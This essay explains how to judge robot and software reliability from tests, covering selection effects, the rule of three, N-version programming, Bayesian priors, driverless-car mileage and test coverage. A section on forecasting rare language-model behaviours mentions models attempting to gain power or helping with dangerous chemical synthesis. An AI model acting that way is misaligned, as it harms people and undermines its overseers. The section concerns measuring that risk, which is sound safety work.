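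Sipper is right about research, but a client buys the pig, not the search that produced it, and needs to know how often that pig flies. Neither success rate, 853 or 1 out of 1,000, measures this. The second paper also has a problem that Sipper doesn't discuss. Suppose none of the 1,000 pigs can fly, but each gets a single test flight with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a gust of wind keeps it aloft. The chance that at least one pig seems to fly is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The researchers could easily rule this out by relaunching the pig that seemed to fly.

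The same thing happens less visibly with success rates. Suppose the engineer evolves 20 controllers, tests each on 100 items and reports the best score. If all 20 have a true rate of 63%, their scores will scatter around 63% with a standard error of 4.8 points. The best of 20 will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so she will report about 72%. With 1,000 equally good controllers, she would report about 78%. These scores are inflated even though she hasn't cheated, and the Wilson interval doesn't correct for this because it assumes that she picked the controller before she saw its score. She should test the winner again on litter not used to choose it, and tell the client how many controllers she tried.

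Picking the best result doesn't always mislead this much. Nolfi compared five network layouts, and the best one beat the other four by so much that luck is a very unlikely explanation, even with five chances.

Researchers who make several comparisons sometimes adjust their statistics, because each comparison is another chance of a fluke. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares two ways of using OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated robot, on three groups of tasks. For one group, the p-value was 0.031. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and many researchers take anything below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Because there were three comparisons, the researchers multiplied the p-value by three and got 0.094, which is above 0.05.

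A success rate also depends on how many attempts each task gets. In *HELIX* (2026), an AI system made ten attempts at each of 100 benchmark tasks. It solved 72 of the tasks at least once, but only 529 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. A user who can check the answers and throw away the bad ones may well care about the 72. A garbage robot gets one attempt a night, so its owner cares more about how often a single attempt succeeds.

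Viewers of a demonstration video usually can't correct for attempts it leaves out. The company Figure released a video in which its humanoid robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that there were no data on error rates or on the number of attempts behind the footage. The video therefore shows only that the robot completed the task once.

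### When nothing changes except the score

Even in a fresh test of a single robot, engineers assume that there is one true success rate to measure. Google's robotics researchers checked this assumption on about the simplest task they had, moving identical foam dice from one bin to another. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) reports about 33,000 trials on two robots over more than five months, all with the same software and trained model. The researchers took the success rate of the last two weeks as a baseline and calculated how far earlier periods differed from it, with 95% intervals.

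If the rate had stayed the same, nearly all of these intervals should have included a change of zero, but only one did. The robots did best in weeks 13 and 14 and worst in weeks 9 and 10, although nobody had deliberately changed anything. Bose and Kuang mention that knocks, wear, lighting and battery charge can affect a robot's results even in a laboratory.

Spread evenly, 33,000 trials make about 3,000 per fortnight, which is enough for a shift of two or three percentage points to cause an interval to exclude zero. So the experiment shows that the rate moved, but not that it moved a lot. More trials would not have solved the problem. As Bose and Kuang point out, they would only have narrowed the intervals and made the differences more obvious.

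When the researchers shuffled the same trials into random groups, the differences disappeared. They therefore recommend comparing two versions of a robot by running both over the same period and choosing at random which one does each trial, so that dim lighting or a worn gripper affects both about equally. They consider a difference measured this way sound, but the success rate itself less informative, because it depends to an unknown degree on conditions at the time.

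This is a problem for the garbage robot's engineer because the client wants the success rate itself. She can use random assignment to show that the new controller beats the old one, but not to predict how clean the floor will be in March. Her best option is probably to spread her tests over many weeks and treat each week as she treated each room, as a group of trials that may succeed or fail together.

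### Robots in strangers' homes

Robots similar to the garbage robot now exist. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, trains neural networks to control robots that have arms and a wheeled base. The company says that its earlier model and other recent ones were tested in places that closely matched their training. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model, trained with data from about 100 homes and then tested in three real homes that were not among them. The robots had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink.

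Black and colleagues averaged ten trials for each task and home. Each score was roughly the share of steps the robot completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. They concluded that the model succeeded consistently in all three homes, and that its results in mock rooms, where they made most of their comparisons, were representative of its results in real ones. They also took some care to account for chance, and reported that one difference between two versions of the model was not statistically significant.

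Still, three homes are a small sample, however many trials take place in each. Black and colleagues report persistent trouble in some environments, for example with unfamiliar drawer handles or cabinets that the robot can hardly open. A bad handle spoils all ten trials, as the dark carpet did in the office.

In April 2026 the company announced a successor. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that this general model performs as well as models tuned for individual tasks and shows the first signs of combining old skills to solve new problems. By Bose and Kuang's standards, a comparison with other models is the sounder kind of claim, but a household also needs to know how well the tuned models performed.

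Figure ran a larger test in September 2026 in 30 homes around San Francisco Bay that its robots had never entered. The new model, Helix 2.5, had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure had trained the robots on these tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new.

The strict rules dealt with several of the problems above. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and gave no partial credit. To pass the tidying task, a robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. Any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all 30 homes and chose it without using any test results, which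 guards against reporting the best of many versions.

The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of human behaviour succeeded about 9% of the time. If the trials were independent, the Wilson interval for the 56% rate would be 52% to 61%. If they were spread evenly, at 14 per home, and the correlation within a home were 0.3, as in the office example (a guess), they would be equivalent to about 86 independent trials, and the interval would be 46% to 66%. In both cases, the gap between 56% and 9% is far too large to be due to luck.

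Figure's 56% isn't directly comparable to the scores for π0.5, which give partial credit for completed steps. A robot that puts 13 of 14 toys in the basket would score about 93% with partial credit, but zero under Figure's rules. If each toy succeeded independently, a robot would need a success rate of about 96% per toy to clear all 14 in 56% of trials. At the garbage robot's rate of 72% per item, it would clear all 14 in only about 1% of trials.

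Figure also designed and ran the test itself. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed the results, and that a household robot would have to be close to perfect, not just successful in most trials.

*HomeLoop* shows, using simulated homes, that testing in thirty homes is much better than testing in one. The researchers tested Gemma on 174 combinations of a task and one of ten homes other than the main house. If every task had gone as it did in the main house, Gemma would have passed 105 combinations (60.3%), but it passed 73 (42.0%). These were the easier combinations, because the researchers had left out 17 that a scripted program written for the tasks could not complete. Gemma had passed 11 tasks in the main house, and it failed 9 of them in at least one of the other homes.

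## How many tests without a failure justify how much confidence?

The garbage robot's engineer can estimate how often it misses a can, because it misses plenty of them. It is harder to estimate how often it throws out papers the researchers want to keep. Suppose the robot came across 1,000 such papers during testing and binned none of them (an invented number, like all the robot's numbers below). That result doesn't justify telling the client that the robot never throws out valuable papers, because a robot that bins one in 2,000 would also pass this test about 61% of the time.

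### The rule of three

Under the binomial model, a robot that bins each valuable paper with chance p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of binning none out of n. The engineer can look for the value of p at which a clean record would be just 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

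After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 1,000 papers, the bound is 0.3%. If the robot comes across 50 valuable papers a week, it could still be losing one about every seven weeks. A client who hears that it lost none in testing probably expects fewer losses than that.

As with the Wilson interval, the 95% describes the method, not this particular robot. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this robot's failure rate is below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on how common good robots are.

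Papers count for less as evidence when their outcomes are linked. If the robot passed the same 20 papers on each of 50 nights without binning any, and it treats a given paper the same way every night, she has only 20 trials and the bound is 14%. If the robot had binned one paper out of 1,000 independent ones, the bound would rise from 3/n, or 0.3%, to about 4.7/n, or 0.47%.

### From one in a thousand to one in a billion

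Safety engineers often want 99% confidence instead of 95%. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so the bound becomes 4.6/n, and an engineer needs about 4,600 tests without a failure to support the claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

This calculation suits equipment that has to act only occasionally, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers rate such equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The Sizewell B reactor in Britain got a software-based shutdown system in the early 1990s, and Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, puts the program at 100,000 lines. The original requirement was a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based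 Systems*, report that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The plant also had a simpler backup system without software, and engineers reviewing the safety of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software. The regulators accepted this figure based on the quality of the development work and a detailed analysis of the program. Extensive tests under realistic conditions supported it directly only after the reactor was licensed.

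To claim a failure rate ten times lower, engineers need ten times as many tests without a failure. Some flight-control equipment in airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that gives the same number. One copy of the equipment would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would take about 34 years.

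Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement isn't unreasonable, although it sounds absurd. With 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, the requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that no kind of testing can show that such software is reliable enough. They begin with the simplest method, running the system until it fails. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that are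 mostly idle. If a system handles one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a single copy can get through 10 billion hours' worth of inputs in 16 days. But a flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

### Why debugging doesn't shorten the wait

Testers usually run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again, and the gaps between failures get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these gaps and extends it, which seems to let an engineer predict a very low failure rate without waiting to observe it.

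Butler and Finelli tried this kind of extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed a handful of bugs. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵. Extending the trend, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. So even if the trend holds exactly, the testing required is as impractical as before.

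Littlewood and Strigini show the same thing on a modest scale in tests of a command-and-control program. After selected failures, they used a growth model to estimate the program's mean time to failure, the average time it would run before failing again.

| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to failure (seconds) | Test time ÷ mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
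| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the test time grew almost twelvefold but the reliability grew less than fourfold, because faults differ in how many inputs trigger them. Testing soon finds a fault that many inputs trigger, and removing it helps a lot. Because few inputs trigger the remaining faults, those faults take longer to find and fixing each one helps less.

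Faults can differ enormously in how often they cause failures. In the 1980s, Edward Adams of IBM studied problem reports from nine large software products. In his data, which Littlewood reprints, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly matters to one user, but a program with 1,000 of them would fail every five years on average, and testers would have almost no chance of finding any particular one.

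### Three programs instead of one

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems out of fairly unreliable parts by using several parts to do the same job. The equivalent in software is N-version programming, where separate teams write N programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority answer.

Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, a given pair fails together on one input in 10¹². There are three pairs, so a majority fails on about 3 inputs in 10¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Each version needs only a few million tests, so this seems to offer extreme reliability with a practical amount of testing.

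Without independence, though, the chance of failure in that hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%, by their calculation.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment that Knight and Leveson ran in the 1980s. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another version they had good reason to trust.

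Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs eight programs failed together. At the average failure rate of 0.0007, eight independent programs would fail together on fewer than one in 10¹⁸ inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Separately written versions of a program fail together more often than independence predicts, partly because people make the same mistakes. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, which makes versions fail together even when the programmers have nothing in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version independently fails on 10%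 of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 1 in a million. Instead they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Voting still helps. According to Daniels and Tudor, Les Hatton calculated from the same experiment that a majority of three versions would fail five to nine times less often than one version. But it is hard to measure how much voting helps in a given case. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see two versions fail at once. They would be tempted to conclude that the failures are independent, and would then estimate the chance of system failure per hour at 3 in 10 billion, which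 is over 300 times too low.

Engineers may soon face this problem more often. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. Versions written by the same model seem unlikely to be more independent than those written by different students.

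### What testing can support

Testing can still give useful numbers for more modest claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers give up on these numbers too easily. Claiming with 99% confidence that software fails on at most one in a million inputs takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's test set-up ran and checked 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine would finish 4.6 million in under eight minutes.

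A rough estimate of a program's failure rate can also change what engineers decide to fix. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails 1 time in 100,000 and the backup 1 time in 100. Engineers who assume the program almost never fails will work on C. But if the program also fails 1 time in 100, it and the backup fail together about 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often as C, so the engineers would be working on the wrong part. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently, which is more plausible for a program and a mechanical part than for two programs.

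Twenty years after their original article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other writers kept crediting them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on claims about software. They had meant only that each claim needs a certain amount of evidence, and that engineers should check whether they can get it. By then cheap computers had made very long tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted.

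Fast computers help the garbage robot's engineer less, because testing the robot for one night in a real office takes a whole night. She could simulate millions of nights, but then her claim also depends on how well the simulator imitates carpets and crumpled paper. All of these calculations also assume that each situation comes up as often in the tests as in real use.

Daniels and Tudor think the whole approach is mistaken for most software, because a program's chance of failure is not the same on every run. Their example is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can hold numbers up to 65,535 and then goes back to zero, which makes the program fail. After 65,535 runs without a failure, a tester can calculate from the rule of three that the failure rate is below 1 in 21,000, even though the next run is certain to fail.

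An engineer could guard against this by making each trial as long as the real use, so that a robot meant to run for a year has to run for a year to count as one trial, but she would then have very few trials. Daniels and Tudor are therefore right that a million copies running for an hour each are much weaker evidence than the total of a million hours suggests. Their objection means that the real bound may be worse than the calculated one, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to claim more reliability than the statistics support.

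They would rather rely on disciplined development and mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements. The safety record of airliners supports this approach. In nearly 30 years, they write, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the industry's main standard failed to meet its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did meet its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous. This record is good evidence of how aviation software turned out, but nobody could have had it in advance, and it transfers badly to a robot with an evolved controller like hers, which has no line-by-line requirements to prove anything against.

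### Adding what the engineer already believes

The rule of three uses only the test results. Engineers usually know other things, such as how earlier products from the same team turned out. In Bayesian statistics, they can express that knowledge as a prior, the probability they assign to each possible failure rate before the test. After the test, they give more weight to the rates that make the observed results likely and less to the others.

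Most of the confidence an observer has after a test can easily come from what they believed before it. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no particular opinion, who thinks all failure rates are equally plausible. After watching a system run for some number of hours without a failure, this observer should give it a 50:50 chance of running for that long again. They then ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to give a system a 50:50 chance of surviving a million hours after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. In their example, the observer had to start by giving it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test raised that by four percentage points.

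Bishop and colleagues developed a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, for experts who can't say how probable they consider every possible rate. The expert states only one belief, for example that she is 99% sure the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. The method then assumes the worst that fits this statement. Before any tests, the worst case is that the rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 if she is right, and that the system always fails if she is wrong. The chance of failure on the next occasion is then

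0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105

or about 1%, nearly all of it from her 1% of doubt.

Fifty tests without a failure rule out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about 2% of the time, because it fails often enough to matter and still has a 36% chance of passing all 50 tests. If we assign our doubt to that possibility, the chance of failure on the next occasion falls to 0.057%.

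The table applies this to the garbage robot. It gives the worst-case chance that the robot throws away the next valuable paper, for engineers with different levels of initial confidence that its loss rate is below 1 in 2,000. The rows for 90% and 50% use the same formula as the published example.

| Confidence before testing | No tests | 50 papers, none lost | 1,000 papers, none lost |
|---|---|---|---|
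| 99% | 1.0% | 0.057% | 0.050% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.13% | 0.054% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60% | 0.078% |

After 50 papers, the confident engineer and the doubtful one have seen the same test, but their answers differ by a factor of ten. After 1,000 papers they mostly agree. Their answers are approaching 0.05%, the 1 in 2,000 that they put in at the start. However many tests the robot passes, the method never gives a lower figure unless the engineer also assigns some probability to the robot being perfect.

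So the method is useful to people with good grounds for their prior, such as the makers of a simple shutdown system who have analysed it line by line. Ronald and Sipper's engineer was amazed that her robot worked at all, so she would struggle to defend a 99% prior, and without one she needs many more papers.

Earlier successes with the same development method give her some support, but less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for someone who starts with no opinion. After n successes out of n, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten excellent robots out of ten would give her 11/12, or a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is not excellent.

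### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had recently been causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

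A self-driving fleet that has fatal crashes needs even more test miles than one with a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, a distance that would include roughly 96 deaths at the human rate. They concluded that developers could not show by test driving alone that their cars were safe before selling them.

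Injuries are far more common, at about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires less than 4 million miles for them. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had reported far more than that by the end of September 2025, with 127 million miles driven without a human driver. It calculated that its cars had been in roughly 80% fewer crashes with injuries, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities.

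Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large over that many miles. Doubts remain about the comparison because Waymo's own researchers did much of the analysis, people don't report every minor crash to the police, and the result applies only to the cities and roads where the cars drove.

Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. At RAND's human rate, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 25% chance of none. At least one death had occurred, in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If the count includes every death in a crash involving a Waymo, the necessary distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If it includes only deaths the car caused, the human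 rate has to be recalculated in the same way. It would be surprising if cars that cause so few serious injuries killed more people than human drivers do, but this is an inference from injuries, and there is not yet enough data on deaths to confirm it.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A language model may answer more questions in a day than its developers can test in a year, so a response too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. By the rule of three, if 1,000 test answers are all harmless, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3,000 per million, at 95% confidence.

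In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tried to learn more from each test. A pass doesn't show how close the system came to failing. But a language model picks its words at random, using probabilities it computes, so researchers can calculate how likely it was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it never gave it. To measure a kind of behaviour instead of one specific answer, they can ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. A question's elicitation probability is their term for the probability that it produces the harmful answer or behaviour.

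For most questions this probability is tiny. The risk in use comes from the few questions where it is highest, and the maximum is likely to rise as users ask more questions. The researchers used extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the highest values often follow a regular pattern, so they fitted a curve to the highest values in their sample and extended it to much larger numbers of questions.

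To use invented numbers, suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions typically has a one in 10⁹ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance, and the most dangerous of a million has about a one in 60 chance. A tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

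The researchers checked their forecasts against larger sets of questions. They reported that they could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, in sets up to 1,000 times as large as those used to make the forecasts.

This improves on counting passes, but it is still an extrapolation, like the reliability growth curves that Butler and Finelli criticised. The researchers could check it only up to the number of questions they were able to ask, and a developer who serves billions may have to extend the curve well beyond that. They acknowledge that they gave no margins of error for their forecasts, and that it would be worth testing in each case whether the pattern fits.

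The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those users will ask. If 1 user in 100,000 writes in a way that the sample doesn't contain, the curve doesn't account for that user. The researchers suggest drawing the questions from past use or a small trial release, and continuing to track the highest elicitation probability once the model is in service. The developer could then see the risk rising before the first harmful answer appeared, and update the forecast as people asked new kinds of questions.

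## How can we tell what the tests have covered?

However many tests the garbage robot's engineer runs, she will leave most possible situations untried. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that programmers can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He reasoned from a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform practically none of them in its working life, but it had to get every one right because nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform.

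One modern processor core, doing a billion multiplications a second, could complete Dijkstra's list in about seven months. But computers now multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing every pair of those at the same speed would take around 10²² years.

The count grows just as quickly for an office. Suppose there are 4 floor coverings, 5 levels of light, 8 arrangements of the chairs, 6 main kinds of litter, 10 places where litter collects and 5 battery levels. Suppose also that the floor may be damp or dry, and that somebody may or may not be working late. (These numbers, and all others for the robot below, are invented.) That makes 192,000 combinations, and testing one a night would take the engineer more than 500 years.

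Dijkstra proposed that we stop treating the mechanism as a black box and write programs whose structure allows a convincing proof. The engineer of an evolved robot can't do that, so she has to choose her few nights of testing carefully.

### Sampling and hunting

To estimate how often the robot will fail in the client's offices, she can draw combinations at random, each as often as it will occur there. She can instead pick the combinations she thinks are most likely to make it fail if she wants to find and remove faults.

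Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, warn testers to keep the results of hand-picked tests separate from those of random tests. If the engineer builds 30 awkward rooms and the robot fails in 12 of them, the 40% failure rate does not estimate how often it will fail for the client. Adding those rooms to her random trials would also spoil the estimate from the trials. They allow one cautious exception. A tester may count the hand-picked tests that fail and ignore those that pass, which makes the estimate more pessimistic.

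Littlewood and Strigini defend random testing, which testers often regard as a poor way to find faults. They argue that the number of faults found is a misleading score when, as in Adams's data, many of them hardly ever cause a failure. Suppose an expert finds nine faults that each spoil one night in 100,000, while random testing finds one that spoils one night in 100. Fixing the nine lowers the failure rate by 0.009 percentage points, and fixing the one lowers it by one point. Random testing is the only method that is more likely to find a fault the more often that fault causes failures in use.

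In John Musa's work on a telephone system at AT&T, 20% of the operations made up 90% of the use, and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. After AT&T tested a new release according to how customers used the system, they reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous release. AT&T introduced other quality techniques at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the testing alone.

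A modest amount of realistic testing can catch important faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on any mission. About 300 realistic simulated launches would have had a 95% chance of exposing it, by the rule of three.

Hunting for faults is still better when a rare failure could do serious harm. Code that handles a hardware breakdown rarely runs, so random tests rarely reach it, even though a fault there may be the worst in the program. Most projects therefore need both kinds of test.

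### Describing normal use

Before the engineer can sample inputs as they occur in use, she needs an operational profile, which describes the kinds of input the robot will meet and how often it will meet each. Littlewood and Strigini explain how to build one. The engineer first decides what counts as a single run, which for the robot is probably one night. Then she lists everything that can affect the result, including conditions not normally called inputs, such as how full the robot's bin already is. If earlier events in the night affect later ones, she has to reproduce whole nights instead of separate rooms. She also needs separate profiles for clients who use the robot differently.

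To estimate the input frequencies, an engineer can divide the inputs into a manageable number of groups and estimate the share of each, replay a record from a similar system, or simulate the system's surroundings. Musa estimated that this work takes from a person-week to a person-year, and about two person-months for a typical project with ten developers.

She needs to know how often conditions occur together, because using a separate frequency for each can produce impossible test cases. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, 45% of a hospital's patients are male and 10% are pregnant. A program that generates test patients by choosing sex and pregnancy independently will make about 4.5% of them pregnant men.

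A profile is easiest to get right for equipment that controls a well-understood physical process. Getting it right is much harder for new products that people use directly, because people find uses that the designers didn't foresee. A profile for the average user of a word processor may not describe any actual user.

To see what an error in the profile does, suppose the robot clears 80% of the litter in tidy rooms and 40% in cluttered ones. Its overall success rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the share of the litter found in each kind of room.

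| Kind of room | Success rate | Share of litter in the tests | Share of litter in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Cluttered | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall | | 72% | 60% |

The profile was wrong by 30 percentage points and the two success rates differ by 40, so the estimate is wrong by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 points. The robot has the same abilities in both columns. If the engineer recorded the results for each kind of room separately, she can correct the estimate once she learns the true shares.

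Errors of this kind matter far more for claims about rare failures. Suppose one valuable paper in 10,000 is of a kind the profile leaves out, and the robot always throws that kind away. If she estimated a loss rate of 1 in 1,000, the true rate would be 1.1 in 1,000, and nobody would notice the difference. If she estimated 1 in a million, the true rate would be about 101 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even a tester with time to run the enormous number of tests needed for such a claim could not trust the profile enough to make it.

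### Counting lines and branches

Testers can also look inside an ordinary program and measure how much of it the tests have exercised. Test coverage is the share of a defined set of items that the tests have reached. For a program, the simplest set is its statements. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is stricter because the tests must make each decision in the program go both ways.

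The garbage robot's controller evolved, but suppose a programmer wrote the small program that decides when the robot may leave its dock. The robot leaves if its battery is charged and either the building is empty or the night guard has given permission. One test in which the robot leaves is enough to execute the statement that sends it out. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the robot stays.

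Aviation uses a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must make each condition true at least once and false at least once, and must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here.

| Test | Building empty | Guard's permission | Battery charged | Robot leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
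| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the building is empty, tests 2 and 3 only in the permission, and tests 1 and 4 only in the battery. Trying every combination would take eight tests. For a decision with ten separate conditions, MC/DC needs about 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Tests 1 and 4 alone would achieve branch coverage, but a program whose author forgot about the guard would pass both. Test 3 catches that mistake. A program that lets the robot out when the building is empty or the guard has agreed, but not when both are true, would still pass all four tests. And if the programmer never thought of keeping the robot in its dock during a fire alarm, the program has no branch for fire alarms, so the tests can reach 100% coverage without simulating one.

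The avionics standard DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, require full MC/DC for the most critical software on an aircraft. Most other developers measure only statement and branch coverage, the two kinds that common programming tools support.

### Do tests with high coverage find more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines, each with hundreds or thousands of tests written by its developers. They drew 31,000 random sets of these tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, and measured each set's coverage. To measure how well the sets found faults, they used a tool that makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A set detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

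They compared the sets using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sets rank in the same order by coverage as by the share of mutants detected, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. When they included sets of all sizes, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every program. But larger sets have both higher coverage and more chances to detect a mutant. When they compared only sets of equal size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

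Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly more informative than counting the statements executed. One likely reason for the weak results is that a test can execute a line without checking what the line did. In one program, the test sets with higher coverage detected a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran.

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage helps developers find neglected parts of a program, but that high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good. They also questioned whether the aviation requirement is worth its cost. This doubt goes further than their evidence, because their random sets of tests rarely reached very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier researchers had found a benefit.

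Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues in criticizing the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (2020). They point out that size and coverage rise together, so holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection. The method also draws a fixed number of tests at random, whereas developers write a test because some part of the program still needs one.

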